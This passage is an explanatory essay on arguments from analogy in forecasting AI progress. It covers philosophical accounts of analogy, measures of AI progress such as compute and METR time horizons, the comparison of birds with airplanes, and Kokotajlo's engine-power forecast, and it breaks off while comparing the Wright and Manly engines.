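# Analogies in arguments about AI progress: birds, planes, rockets and brains

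## What an argument from analogy claims

An argument from analogy starts with two things that are alike in some known ways and concludes that they are alike in another way. People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on such arguments, comparing AI with aircraft, engines, rockets, brains and evolution. Some use them to argue that AI will keep improving or reach a given level of ability, and others to argue that it will not.

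Writers have used analogies to describe AI since the field began. For *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore (2017) read roughly 200 articles from *Scientific American* and *New Scientist*, published from 1950 to 1975, and found that recurring analogies were one of three main patterns in how the two magazines presented AI. In one of those articles, from 1950, W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers behind the great computing machines had copied their own brains without realizing it.

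### Source and target

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, called the source, to support but never prove a conclusion about another case, called the target. When people pointed to birds as a reason to expect flying machines, birds were the source and the machines were the target. In arguments about AI progress, the target is AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of the argument: the source and the target share certain known features, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it.

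In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out arguments from analogy in two columns. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest example, a table someone might use to consider whether there are humans on the Moon.

| Earth | Moon | Kind of analogy |
|---|---|---|
| spherical | spherical | positive |
| atmosphere | no atmosphere | negative |
| humans | ? | neutral |

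The positive analogy consists of the known similarities and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy is everything true of the source that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out for the target. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced these terms in 1921. Someone who argues from analogy proposes that an item in the neutral analogy will turn out to be a similarity.

The rows of the table show how the two cases resemble each other, and the columns show how the features of each case depend on one another, as human life depends on air. Hesse required the two cases to share some observable features and the relations within each column to be causal. She also required that no essential feature of the source be among the known differences. The argument for humans on the Moon fails this last requirement because humans need air, which the Moon lacks, and the Moon's being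 round doesn't make up for that.

These rules are a little too strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would exclude every analogy in mathematics, where one fact does not cause another. The square has the largest area of all rectangles with the same perimeter, and that is a good reason to suspect that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with the same surface area. Which features are essential also depends on the conclusion being argued for. For example, the Moon's lack of an atmosphere ruins an argument about people on the Moon but does not affect one about its gravity.

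### Why counting similarities fails

A long list of similarities does not by itself make an analogy strong. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that the other planets, like Earth, orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that living creatures inhabited them.

But a list of similarities can grow without supporting any conclusion. The philosopher Peter Achinstein gave a deliberately absurd example. Among swans, "has the same color as" follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Everything has the relation to itself, if A has it to B then B has it to A, and if A has it to B and B has it to C, then A has it to C. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude that congruent line segments do too.

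The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a better test. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009) he argues that a good analogical argument must state a clear relationship that is capable of generalization. That comes to two conditions:

- Prior association: in the source, there is a clear connection between the shared features and the feature that the conclusion is about. The connection can be a cause, a mathematical proof or a statistical correlation.
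- Potential for generalization: there is reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no known critical difference stands in the way.

According to Easwaran's review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha divides features into critical and secondary ones. An analogy makes its conclusion plausible if the two cases share at least one critical feature and have no known critical differences. One critical difference defeats the argument, however many similarities remain, while secondary features only make it somewhat stronger or weaker.

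Reid's argument looks different after this sorting. His list leaves out air and liquid water, which life on Earth depends on. As Easwaran recounts, the case for life on Mars weakened greatly when scientists found that the planet lacked both, and recovered when they found that it had had both several billion years ago. Reid did list moons, but they may weaken his argument. Some scientists conjecture that life on Earth began in tide pools. The moons of Mars are too small to raise tides, so if the conjecture is right, Reid listed a critical difference as a similarity.

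Requiring only one shared critical feature is a weak standard, and an analogy that meets it supports only a modest conclusion. Bartha defends the standard by comparing it to shopping for a used car. Suppose a buyer is still considering one car, and a second car matches it in some respect that matters to her and, as far as she knows, differs in no respect that matters. She has no reason to rule out the second car, though she doesn't yet have a reason to buy it. "Plausible" in this sense means worth investigating, and showing that a conclusion is likely requires further evidence.

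No formula separates good analogies from bad ones. The philosopher John Norton argues that each analogy depends on particular facts about its subject, and Bartha (2020) agrees that no universal schema exists. Easwaran complains that Bartha leaves too much to "good judgment", which is fair, though nobody has found a way to avoid relying on judgment. In practice, anyone judging a comparison between AI and aircraft has to learn something about aircraft.

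*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A computer chip looks nothing like a brain, but under this definition that is no objection to comparing them. Someone who objects has to argue that the chip lacks some relation that matters in the brain.

### Four uses of an analogy

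People put analogies to four different uses, and the uses demand very different amounts of likeness.

The least demanding use of an analogy is to prove that something is possible. A single bird is enough to show that an object heavier than air can fly. Such an existence proof does not show whether people can build the thing, when, or at what cost.

An analogy can also refute a claim that something is necessary. A single airplane disproves the claim that nothing can fly without flapping its wings. Someone who made that claim can still retreat to a narrower one, such as that intelligence requires copying nature even though flight does not. The analogy refutes only the general claim, and the narrower one needs a separate argument.

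Forecasting from an analogy is much harder. Predicting a date or a rate of improvement for AI from the history of another technology requires that the same kind of cause drive improvement in both, that the pace carry over, and that nothing in AI's case interrupt it. Any one of these conditions can fail even if the others hold.

Finally, people use analogies to illustrate beliefs that they hold on other grounds, so refuting the analogy does not refute the belief. Illustrations can still mislead. West and Travis (1991), in *The Computational Metaphor and Artificial Intelligence*, draw on Earl MacCormac's work to warn that when a catchy metaphor is repeated often enough, people come to take it as literal truth, even if the similarities behind it are doubtful. Their example is the picture of the atom as a tiny solar system, which was still popular in the United States in the 1950s, after physicists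 had abandoned it. Scientists can be misled too. For years, some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks and searched the light that atoms give off for the patterns of a vibrating fork. Quantum theory later explained that light quite differently.

An analogy can support one claim and fail to support another. The microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes refute the claim that nothing can live in such cold, but they are very weak evidence that the next probe will find life on Mars. Life elsewhere on Earth could have supplied those lakes with microbes, while Mars may never have had any. A closer resemblance to Antarctica does not make life on Mars more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Antarctica is more like the freezing Mars of today than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, yet the warmer Mars was probably the better place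 for life.

### Continued improvement and reaching a threshold

Arguments about AI progress tend to conflate the conclusion that AI will keep improving with the conclusion that it will reach some threshold, meaning a stated level of ability. A common threshold is human-level AI, which matches people across most intellectual tasks.

The claim that AI will keep improving and the claim that it will pass a particular threshold don't imply each other. A test score that starts at 80 and closes half of its remaining distance to 90 every year will go to 85, 87.5, 88.75 and so on, always rising but never reaching 91. AI could also pass a threshold next year and then stop improving. So an analogy that supports steady progress may not show how far that progress will go, and a good argument that growth must slow down leaves open whether that happens before or after the threshold.

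Early data rarely show whether growth will reach a ceiling. Many technologies follow an S-curve, in which growth starts out roughly exponential and then levels off. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation organization METR, explains that the left side of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of where the curve will flatten. METR fits an exponential to its own measurements because it has seen no sign of slowing, which is a sound reason to describe past growth that way but does not rule out a ceiling.

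Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that claims such as "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" require a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. AI capability has no such scale, so the shape of a trend depends partly on the choice of measure. A claim about a threshold avoids some of this trouble because it needs only a test that AI passes or fails, though people still have to agree on the test.

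### How people measure AI progress

Researchers have no single good scale for AI progress, so they track several quantities. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, based on data from 2012 to 2023, and uses a different method to estimate 16 to 60 times a year for 2023 to 2025. Over three years, a threefold annual gain compounds to 27-fold and a sixtyfold gain to 216,000-fold, so a forecast can depend almost entirely on which estimate the forecaster chooses.

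Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer that uses four times as much training compute, with methods six times as efficient, has 24 times the effective compute.

A scaling law is a measured regularity that links a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size, data and training compute. Loss comes from the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after that stage. Loss does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A scaling law for loss is therefore only indirect evidence about what a finished model can do.

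A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to the model. They then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time humans needed, and find the task length at which that chance is 50%. The result measures how difficult a task the model can handle, not how long it can run unattended. METR (2026) found that time horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

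These quantities depend on each other, which matters when extending a trend. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) treats time horizon as a product of training compute and algorithms. Both time horizon and compute have grown exponentially since 2019, but it is unclear whether compute will keep growing that fast through 2030. In the paper's model, slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress.

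### Four questions for any comparison

Benjamin Franklin had seen pointed metal rods attract what he called the electrical fluid in his laboratory, so in 1749 he predicted that they would also attract lightning. His argument shows how to question any comparison, including those between AI and something else.

1. What corresponds to what? Franklin matched electricity in the laboratory with lightning, and a small metal point with a rod in the open air.
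2. Which shared feature carries the conclusion? Franklin listed twelve shared properties, among them giving light, melting metals and killing animals. He knew of no causal link between any of them and attraction to points, so he had to rely on how consistently the two cases agreed.
3. Which difference could break it? Lightning is vastly more powerful than anything in Franklin's laboratory, and what points did there might not have worked on that scale.
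4. What observation would decide? If nobody can name one, the comparison is at best an illustration. Franklin could name one, and he ended his list of similarities with a request: "Let the experiment be made."

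## Birds, planes and the need to copy nature

The oldest comparison in arguments about AI pairs brains with birds and intelligent machines with airplanes. Its conclusion is that a machine may be intelligent without working like a brain, and it has four premises:

1. Birds fly, so something heavier than air can fly.
2. Brains are intelligent, so a physical object can be intelligent.
3. Airplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, so flight does not require copying a bird.
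4. Intelligence is like flight in this respect: whatever makes a brain intelligent does not depend on the biology that happens to produce it in people.

In this argument, birds show that flight is possible, brains show that intelligence is possible, and airplanes show that a machine can fly without copying nature. Airplanes are relevant to AI only if intelligence is like flight in this respect, a premise people rarely state.

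### From Leonardo to the Boeing 747

Leonardo da Vinci described a bird as an instrument that works by mathematical law, and he thought it "within the capacity of men to reproduce with all its movements." He was right that flight follows mathematical law, but the airplanes that succeeded about four centuries later did not flap their wings.

Howard Campaigne, a mathematician at the US National Security Agency, quoted Leonardo in *Time Is*, a September 1964 talk on machine intelligence. Opponents of flight had once argued that God would have given people wings if He had meant them to fly. Campaigne said that two components "unknown in nature", the propeller and the internal combustion engine, made flight possible, and that the people who developed them cared more about engines than about birds. He concluded that AI researchers should start with the machine and find out what limits it, since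 psychologists did not understand human abilities well enough to copy them. He expected people to eventually stop asking whether machines can think, as they had stopped asking how closely they could imitate a bird.

Campaigne's reading list included *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, by Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, which RAND issued in 1960 and the magazine *Datamation* printed in 1963. Armer compared intelligence with the ability to get from place to place, which has many aspects. A car is faster than a person on foot but can't climb stairs, and the question of which is better at transport overall has no sensible answer. If intelligence is like that, machines can surpass people in some respects while being much worse in others.

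The roboticist Rodney Brooks told a less encouraging story in *Intelligence without Representation* (1991). A time machine takes a group of flight researchers from the 1890s and puts them in the cabin of a Boeing 747 for a few hours. They go home certain that artificial flight is possible on a grand scale, and start work on copying the seats, double-paned windows and plastics they saw. Brooks was mocking colleagues who studied the most noticeable parts of human intelligence, such as explicit reasoning, and neglected perception and movement. The 747 is better proof than any bird that artificial flight is possible, but seeing it doesn't help his researchers choose what to copy.

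Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, use flight to argue against the goal of passing the Turing test. In the test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Hayes and Ford compare this to demanding an aircraft whose flight nobody could distinguish from a bird's. Early builders did fix beaks to their machines, and a textbook on airplane design still included flapping wings in 1911. Nobody knew how birds flew, so Hayes and Ford think copying everything was a reasonable way to find out which parts mattered. But they argue that progress came when engineers stopped imitating birds and worked separately on problems such as lift and stability.

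Their target differs slightly from the one in the four premises. The Turing test requires a machine to behave like a person, whereas airplanes are supposed to refute the claim that a machine must work like a brain inside. Language models learn from text that people wrote and imitate human behavior very closely, but their internal machinery is far from a copy of a brain. Aviation has no good counterpart to this, because nobody built an airplane by training it on the recorded movements of millions of birds.

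### The birds' side of the argument

Satirists have used the comparison to mock people who doubt that AI will get far. In *Artificial Flight and Other Myths*, a 2010 piece from the webcomic Dresden Codak, a puffin with a doctorate tells his fellow birds why artificial flight is a fantasy. He defines true flight as powered, feathered movement through the air by flapping, which excludes bats and insects. To achieve "Strong A.F.", a machine would have to pass the Tern Test by convincing an average bird that it is a bird. He objects that nobody can explain how to rebuild the feathers, and warns that even a working wing might be only a "hollow doll" if the essence of flight lies somewhere deeper in the cells.

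The joke works best against definitions of intelligence that include the human way of being intelligent. No machine will ever meet such a definition, but we can't infer from this what machines will be able to do. The joke works less well against doubts about feasibility, since readers laugh at the puffin only because they know that planes fly. If he had dismissed perpetual motion machines in the same pompous tone, he would have been right.

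A 2022 satire argues that messenger pigeons' jobs are safe because no airplane can catch a goat and throw it off a cliff, as an eagle can, or even push rival eggs out of a nest, as a cuckoo chick can. Airplanes transformed war and travel without being able to do either. This is a fair reply to anyone who points to a task AI fails at and infers that AI won't matter much. But it doesn't support predictions of human-level AI, because airplanes never match birds at everything, in the satire or in reality.

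### Knowing when a machine has succeeded

Anyone at Kitty Hawk in 1903 could see whether the Wright brothers' machine was flying, but there is no such test for intelligence. Campaigne asked his colleagues what would count as an intelligent machine and despaired of getting them to agree. Some would accept a machine that outperformed at least one human being, a standard he thought machines might already have met. Others wanted one that outperformed every human being, and he wondered who would then judge it.

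The Turing test was meant to settle this, but Hayes and Ford show that the result depends heavily on the judge. A machine may pass because it is intelligent or because the judge asked poor questions. The test also can't measure partial progress, since a player who gives himself away 10% of the time nearly always loses. And judges keep changing their idea of what is human. In the Loebner competition, a contest modeled on the test, some judges decided that one woman was a machine because she wrote long, well-organized paragraphs full of information.

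In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the AI researcher Yann LeCun says that human intelligence is specialized for what helped our species survive and is not general at all, which is why a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. LeCun has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain. But if he is right about specialization, the human brain proves only that the human range of abilities is possible. Someone who expects machines to go well beyond that range needs another argument. Airplanes offer a little support, since they fly faster and farther than any bird and so show that technology can exceed nature's best example.

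Most of the difficulty goes away if the argument is about particular tasks. Whether a machine has won at chess or proved a theorem is about as clear as whether it is staying in the air. Campaigne suggested that a chess rule against mechanical aids would be a sign that machines were getting close, and chess officials now search players for phones. Once machines do a task well, the comparison with flight is no longer needed to show that the task doesn't require something like a brain. It still matters for the tasks that remain.

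### What airplanes still can't do

Birds can land on twigs, heal their own broken bones and reproduce. Hayes and Ford doubted that an airplane would ever land on a tree branch or scoop a fish from the sea, and they concluded that no aircraft would pass a Turing test for flight. They didn't consider this a failure of aviation, because nobody needs an airplane to do these things.

In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) object to the analogy mainly because aeronautical engineers do not aim at "bird-level" flight, while many AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. If engineers wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and land gently on a branch, they would have to study closely how birds do it. The paper therefore argues that researchers who want machines with an animal's common sense about the physical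 world should study animals.

Small flying robots give this some support. According to *Biological Engineering* (2025), fixed-wing aircraft still hover and maneuver less well than flying animals, and small machines that imitate the mechanics of flapping wings now do better in precision and energy efficiency. In 2021, William Roderick and colleagues at Stanford got a drone to land on branches with legs modeled on a falcon's. But the drone had rotors, and helicopters had been hovering without flapping since before the Second World War. Engineers who want a bird's abilities have good reason to study birds, but other mechanisms may also provide those abilities.

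Zador and colleagues are right that the difference in goals matters, and it makes the comparison a poor basis for predicting human-level AI. After more than a century of aviation, aircraft far surpass birds in speed, range and cargo capacity but still fall short of them in many other ways. If AI followed the same course, it would remain superhuman at some things and inept at others indefinitely. But demand may explain much of this pattern. Hardly anyone has paid for an airplane that can perch, whereas AI companies spend heavily on closing the gaps in their models' abilities.

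Predictions that machines will never do something have often been wrong. Along with the examples of the branch and the fish, Hayes and Ford suggested that human conversation might always be beyond computers. By 2022, Zador and colleagues were describing language models as able to hold "surprisingly cogent conversations".

### How much the designers learned from birds

The usual story is that engineers achieved flight once they stopped imitating birds. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) quotes a version from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which the Wright brothers and others turned to wind tunnels and aerodynamics instead.

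The Wrights' own papers don't fit this story well, because they show that Wilbur learned from birds. According to Centennial of Flight's *The Experiments of 1899*, the only serious books on flight the brothers found at first were Étienne-Jules Marey's, about how birds fly. Smithsonian Education reproduces a letter in which Wilbur described buzzards regaining their balance after a gust by twisting the tips of their wings. The brothers steered their own machines by twisting the wings. In his 1901 lecture *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur said that someone who merely watches a bird thinks it has only its flapping to attend to, when flapping is "a very small part of its mental labor".

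Hayes and Ford overstate their case when they write that engineers did not discover the airfoil, the curved wing section that produces lift, in nature. Otto Lilienthal, who measured the lift of curved surfaces before the Wrights did, had studied storks and called his book *Birdflight as the Basis of Aviation*. Engineers took principles such as curvature and twisting from birds but did not copy their feathers or flapping.

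In *Brains, Planes, Blimps, and Algorithms*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer ai dan says that people who debate whether AI is more like a brain or an algorithm might as well debate whether airplanes are more like birds or blimps. He thinks AI is more like a brain and airplanes are more like birds. An airplane's wing has no feathers and doesn't flap or fold, but he argues that it is still a wing and that the early designers were right to keep the word.

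AI researchers have borrowed from nature in a similar way. Zador and colleagues trace convolutional networks, which made modern image recognition possible, to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual system of cats, and reinforcement learning to research on how animals learn. They also complain that such borrowing has become far less common, but AI has improved fastest in the years when researchers borrowed least, which rather undercuts their case that AI needs more of it. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that studying brains can help.

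### Is there an aerodynamics of intelligence?

Birds and planes resemble each other, and aerodynamics also explains the lift on both kinds of wing with the same equations, so an engineer can work out which features of a bird matter for flight. Bartha's account of analogies calls these features critical and the others secondary. The premise that intelligence is like flight needs a comparable explanation that covers both brains and computers and identifies which of their features are critical.

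Hayes and Ford think AI already has its equivalent of aerodynamic theory in computer science, with psychology as the study of natural flight and AI as aeronautical engineering. *Artificial Intelligence: building birds out of beer cans*, a 1987 paper that went online in 2009, instead compares AI itself to aerodynamics, defining it as a search for general laws of intelligence in people and machines. The best support for this view is Turing's discovery that computers built very differently can carry out the same computations. If what neurons do is computation, a machine made of other parts could in principle do it too.

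That is enough to make the premise plausible, but the theory of computation is a much weaker tool than aerodynamics. Engineers can use aerodynamics to calculate whether a given wing will lift a given weight, but no part of computer science lets anyone calculate whether a particular network, trained in a particular way, will be able to run a company.

Banerjee (2025), in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds*, defends the comparison but also sees this limit. He argues that human thinking reflects biological constraints, such as slow neurons and limited memory, that engineers have no reason to reproduce. He adds that systems such as the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold already perform superbly without reasoning like people. But he warns that the comparison may mislead because well-understood physical laws govern flight, whereas intelligence depends more on goals,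 values and contexts.

Other critics doubt that brains and neural networks have much in common beyond their results. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023), a reply to the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi, uses birds and airplanes to argue that similar performance does not show that two systems work the same way. Neural networks need many orders of magnitude more data than people do, and even when they perform well, they don't make the errors people make while learning. *The relationship between Biological and Artificial Intelligence* (Čevora, 2019) argues that when networks do approach tasks the way brains do, the similarity comes from their designers' decisions.

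If language models work nothing like brains, their successes are strong evidence that intelligent behavior doesn't require a brain's mechanism. But the brain is then weaker evidence about how far these models can go. A gull shows what a glider might achieve because the same laws of aerodynamics keep both in the air. If brains and language models share no such principles, human abilities show only that some arrangement of matter can produce them, and today's networks may or may not be another such arrangement.

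### Dates, methods and better evidence

So the argument refutes the claim that an intelligent machine must work like a brain. Like any existence proof, it doesn't show when such a machine could be built or what resources it would take, which can be far more than nature uses. Zador and colleagues write that training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, used over 1,000 megawatt-hours, while a human brain runs on about 20 watts. The energy used in training would run one brain for about 5,700 years.

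The argument also doesn't favor any particular method. Some people cite airplanes as a reason to ignore biology. George (2017), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, replies that a catapult can also put an object in the air, and that researchers who wanted real flight would have done well to study how this differed from what birds do. He advised AI researchers to compare deep learning with human intelligence in the same way. He may have been wrong about deep learning, since the time horizons that METR measures have kept rising, whereas a stone from a catapult soon comes down. But the evidence against him comes from METR's measurements, and the fact that airplanes don't flap their wings adds nothing to it.

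Principles shown to hold in both brains and AI models would strengthen the argument most. The best-known candidate comes from reinforcement learning. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that certain dopamine cells signal the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it received, and a family of learning algorithms uses the same quantity. If Čevora is right, similarities that designers built in are weak evidence, and better evidence would come from networks that develop a brain's solution without being designed to. A striking example would be a network that learned language from as much speech as a child hears and made the mistakes children make while learning.

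The argument would weaken if every kind of machine lacked some ability until engineers copied a specific feature of the brain, and machines then quickly gained it. The benefits of copying reported so far are more modest. *Biological Engineering* describes artificial networks that solve problems with less computation once their designers add features of real nerve cells, which makes an existing ability more efficient without adding a new one.

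## Engine power, computing power and the date of a breakthrough

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo tries to date the invention of the airplane from the history of engines, since the existence of birds gives no date, and he forecasts AI by the same reasoning. His method depends on a key variable, a single measurable quantity that determines when a technology becomes possible. He picks engine power per unit of weight for flight, and the size of a neural network together with the length of its training for AI.

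The forecast is about "transformative AI". Kokotajlo doesn't define the term, but his examples of what such AI could do include managing corporations, leading armies and designing new chips. He says sufficiently powerful research tools would also count, even if they were less capable than people in other ways.

### The forecast

Kokotajlo stages a debate between Shorty, who expects transformative AI soon, and Longs, who doesn't. In the late 1800s, Shorty would have argued about flight like this:

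1. Birds are winged creatures that push themselves through the air, so winged machines should be able to do it too.
2. Machines can't fly yet because engines are too weak for their weight, but engines are improving quickly.
3. Once engines match bird muscle in power per unit of weight, a flying machine will be possible in principle, and working out the details should take only a few years more.

The argument about AI has the same steps. Brains are giant neural networks, and in 2021 the largest artificial network was about a thousandth the size of a human brain. Once developers can train a network as big as a brain for as long as a human lifetime, human-level AI should be possible in principle and follow within a few years. Kokotajlo deliberately leaves open how to measure size and training time, so this milestone has no agreed value. Whether models have passed it depends on disputed estimates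 of the brain's computing power.

Longs answers that nobody knows what the key variables are. For example, nobody knows why brains learn from far less data than artificial networks. In the 1800s, he would have said that nobody knew how birds soar for long distances without flapping. He adds that evolution took billions of generations to produce people, or birds, so the "details" may take a very long time to work out. Kokotajlo writes the two sets of objections in nearly the same words to show that sensible-sounding doubts about flight turned out to be wrong.

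### What the engine data show

Kokotajlo reports that he chose power per unit of weight as his measure before he had any data. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 airplane and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. Their graph shows this ratio rising over time, with the first airplane appearing at about the point where engines matched birds. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who invented the airplane, but not in which decade.

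Choosing the variable first guards against the common mistake of picking one to fit the date, since anyone who searches through enough quantities will find one that crossed some line in 1903. But this protection is limited, because Kokotajlo already knew when the airplane appeared and had surely heard that engines used to be heavy.

The data are also rough. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Many figures for steam engines include the weight of the whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guesses that half of that weight is not engine. The line for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo says the graph would look much the same if the average bird had muscles twice or half as powerful for their weight. That supports the general trend, but a line that can move that far is a poor guide to the decade in which engines crossed it.

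He thinks the history of flight is evidence that transformative AI will arrive around the brain-and-lifetime milestone, "but it is weak evidence."

### Why the brain's complexity may say little

Kokotajlo has more confidence in a separate claim, that the complexity, mystery and efficiency of the brain are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. He asks the reader to imagine that a simple network, ten times the size of his brain and trained for ten times as long, would be enough for transformative AI. Would human brains look any different in that world? He thinks not, and gives five reasons:

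- Evolved creatures are usually hard to understand, even when a simple machine can do the same job. Before the Wrights, people who watched buzzards glide without flapping guessed that the birds drew some lifting essence from the air, because few realized that air moves up and down.
- A brain ten times as large would use ten times as much energy, slow the animal down and make birth even more difficult, so evolution had a strong reason to find savings.
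- A childhood ten times as long would give a predator more chances, so evolution had reason to build in instincts and reduce the amount of learning.
- Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so clever refinements cost it almost nothing extra.
- A capable brain with no instincts might not care about reproducing, and much of the brain's complexity may exist to make sure that it does.

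If the brain would look the same whether AI is easy or hard, we can't use it to judge which is true. This is a good argument, but it also limits what Shorty can claim, because the brain is then no evidence that a simple design will work either.

Kokotajlo criticizes the argument that transformative AI is far away because the brain has some important property that nobody knows how to give a machine and that evolution took ages to produce. Anyone making this argument also has to show that transformative AI needs the property. Airplanes, for example, turned out not to need flapping wings or a bird's ability to take off from rough ground. They also have to show that developers won't be able to supply the property soon after their networks are big enough and trained for long enough. Developers might find a way through automated search, borrowing from biology or ordinary ingenuity, and larger networks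 may make the problem easier.

### Data efficiency as a test case

Kokotajlo applies the comparison between birds and planes to data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. In the weak version of the objection, people learn from far less data than AI does, and a person who learned as slowly as an AI would be severely disabled, so transformative AI must be far off. He replies that a bird that wasted as much energy as an airplane would soon die, yet airplanes work fine.

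He then builds a stronger version of the argument that AI needs to be as data-efficient as humans. There is plenty of data for driving trucks or working in a call center, but automating those jobs would not transform the world. Nobody can run a company thousands of times for practice. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes, and the world would have changed by the time it had enough experience.

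There are several arguments that AI won't soon learn from data as efficiently as people do. Researchers have tried for decades to achieve this and failed. Networks do become more data-efficient as they grow, but extending the trend by a few orders of magnitude still leaves them behind people. Using computers to find a better design might take a search on the scale of evolution. Efficient learning also doesn't seem to require a network the size of a brain, so if decades of work on small networks haven't produced it, another decade with bigger ones may not help.

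Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but doesn't accept it. He made up its factual claims because they would persuade him if true. He had not checked them and suspected that some were false. He also suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued equally well that flying machines needed to be as energy-efficient as birds, or that working out how to steer them would take many decades.

Later events have counted against both halves of the argument. Some readers thought that EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari video games from about two hours of play, had already undermined the claim that efficient learning was decades away. An Atari game is much simpler to learn than running a company, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Language models still need vastly more text than any person reads, yet the time horizons METR measures have kept growing. At least for software, then, human-level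 data efficiency has been less necessary than the stronger argument assumed.

### The energy efficiency of birds and planes

The claim that airplanes didn't need a bird's efficiency is easy to check. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compared two animals with nine machines, in order to inform expectations about how AI might compare with biological minds. It used two measures: distance traveled per unit of energy, and the same figure multiplied by the mass of the flyer. These are its middle estimates for five of them:

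| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butt's Farm (model airplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |

When efficiency is adjusted for mass, the Wright Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross. Kokotajlo's argument depends on the fact that it flew despite this inefficiency. Even the 747 was two to eight times less efficient than the albatross. Without the adjustment, the gap between animals and planes is enormous, largely because the measure favors anything tiny. *Flights of wonder*, which announced the results, concludes that "Evolution mostly won" and estimates that a monarch butterfly can probably fly at least 100 kilometers on the energy in a quarter of a raspberry.

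In 2022 AI Impacts added the Airbus Zephyr S, an unmanned solar-powered airplane, which put machines ahead on the measure that includes mass. Its score of 111.7 was about 50 times the albatross's. But AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) calculated this score by dividing the 56,000 kilometers the airplane flew in 26 days by the energy in a single charge of its batteries, without counting the solar energy it collected during the flight.

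Assuming the Zephyr emptied and refilled its batteries once a day, its score falls to about 4.3, and counting the solar power that its motors used directly would lower it further. The albatross scored between 1.4 and 3.0, but its score also leaves out free energy, which the bird takes from the wind. After this rough correction, the two are about level. AI Impacts considers the whole comparison weak evidence because it covers so few flyers, none of which evolved or were designed purely to save energy.

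### The better engine lost

Kokotajlo's claim about the decade is harder to test, but the Wrights had a rival, Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution. Langley had flown unpiloted steam-powered models in 1896 and then built a full-sized machine, the Aerodrome. His assistant Charles Manly developed its engine. According to Google Arts & Culture, it weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, a ratio no other engine beat until 1906.

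The Wrights' 1903 engine weighed 140 pounds with its flywheel, according to Museums Victoria. Leonard Hobbs, in *The Wright Brothers' Engines and Their Design* (1971), puts its power on the first flight at about 12 horsepower. Manly's engine also weighed 140 pounds once he had added two light flywheels, so the power of the two engines can be compared directly.

| Engine | Horsepower | Weight with flywheels | Horsepower per pound |
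|---|---|---|---|
| Wright, 1903 | 12 | 140 lb | 0.09 |
| Manly, for the Aerodrome | 52.4 | 140 lb | 0.37 |

Manly's engine produced more than four times as much power per pound as the Wright engine. Weights from this period are unreliable because some include water and accessories and others don't. But Manly's engine still produced almost four times as much power per pound if the Wright engine weighed 180 pounds, the highest figure Hobbs gives, and Manly's weighed 207 pounds, including all its equipment and cooling water.

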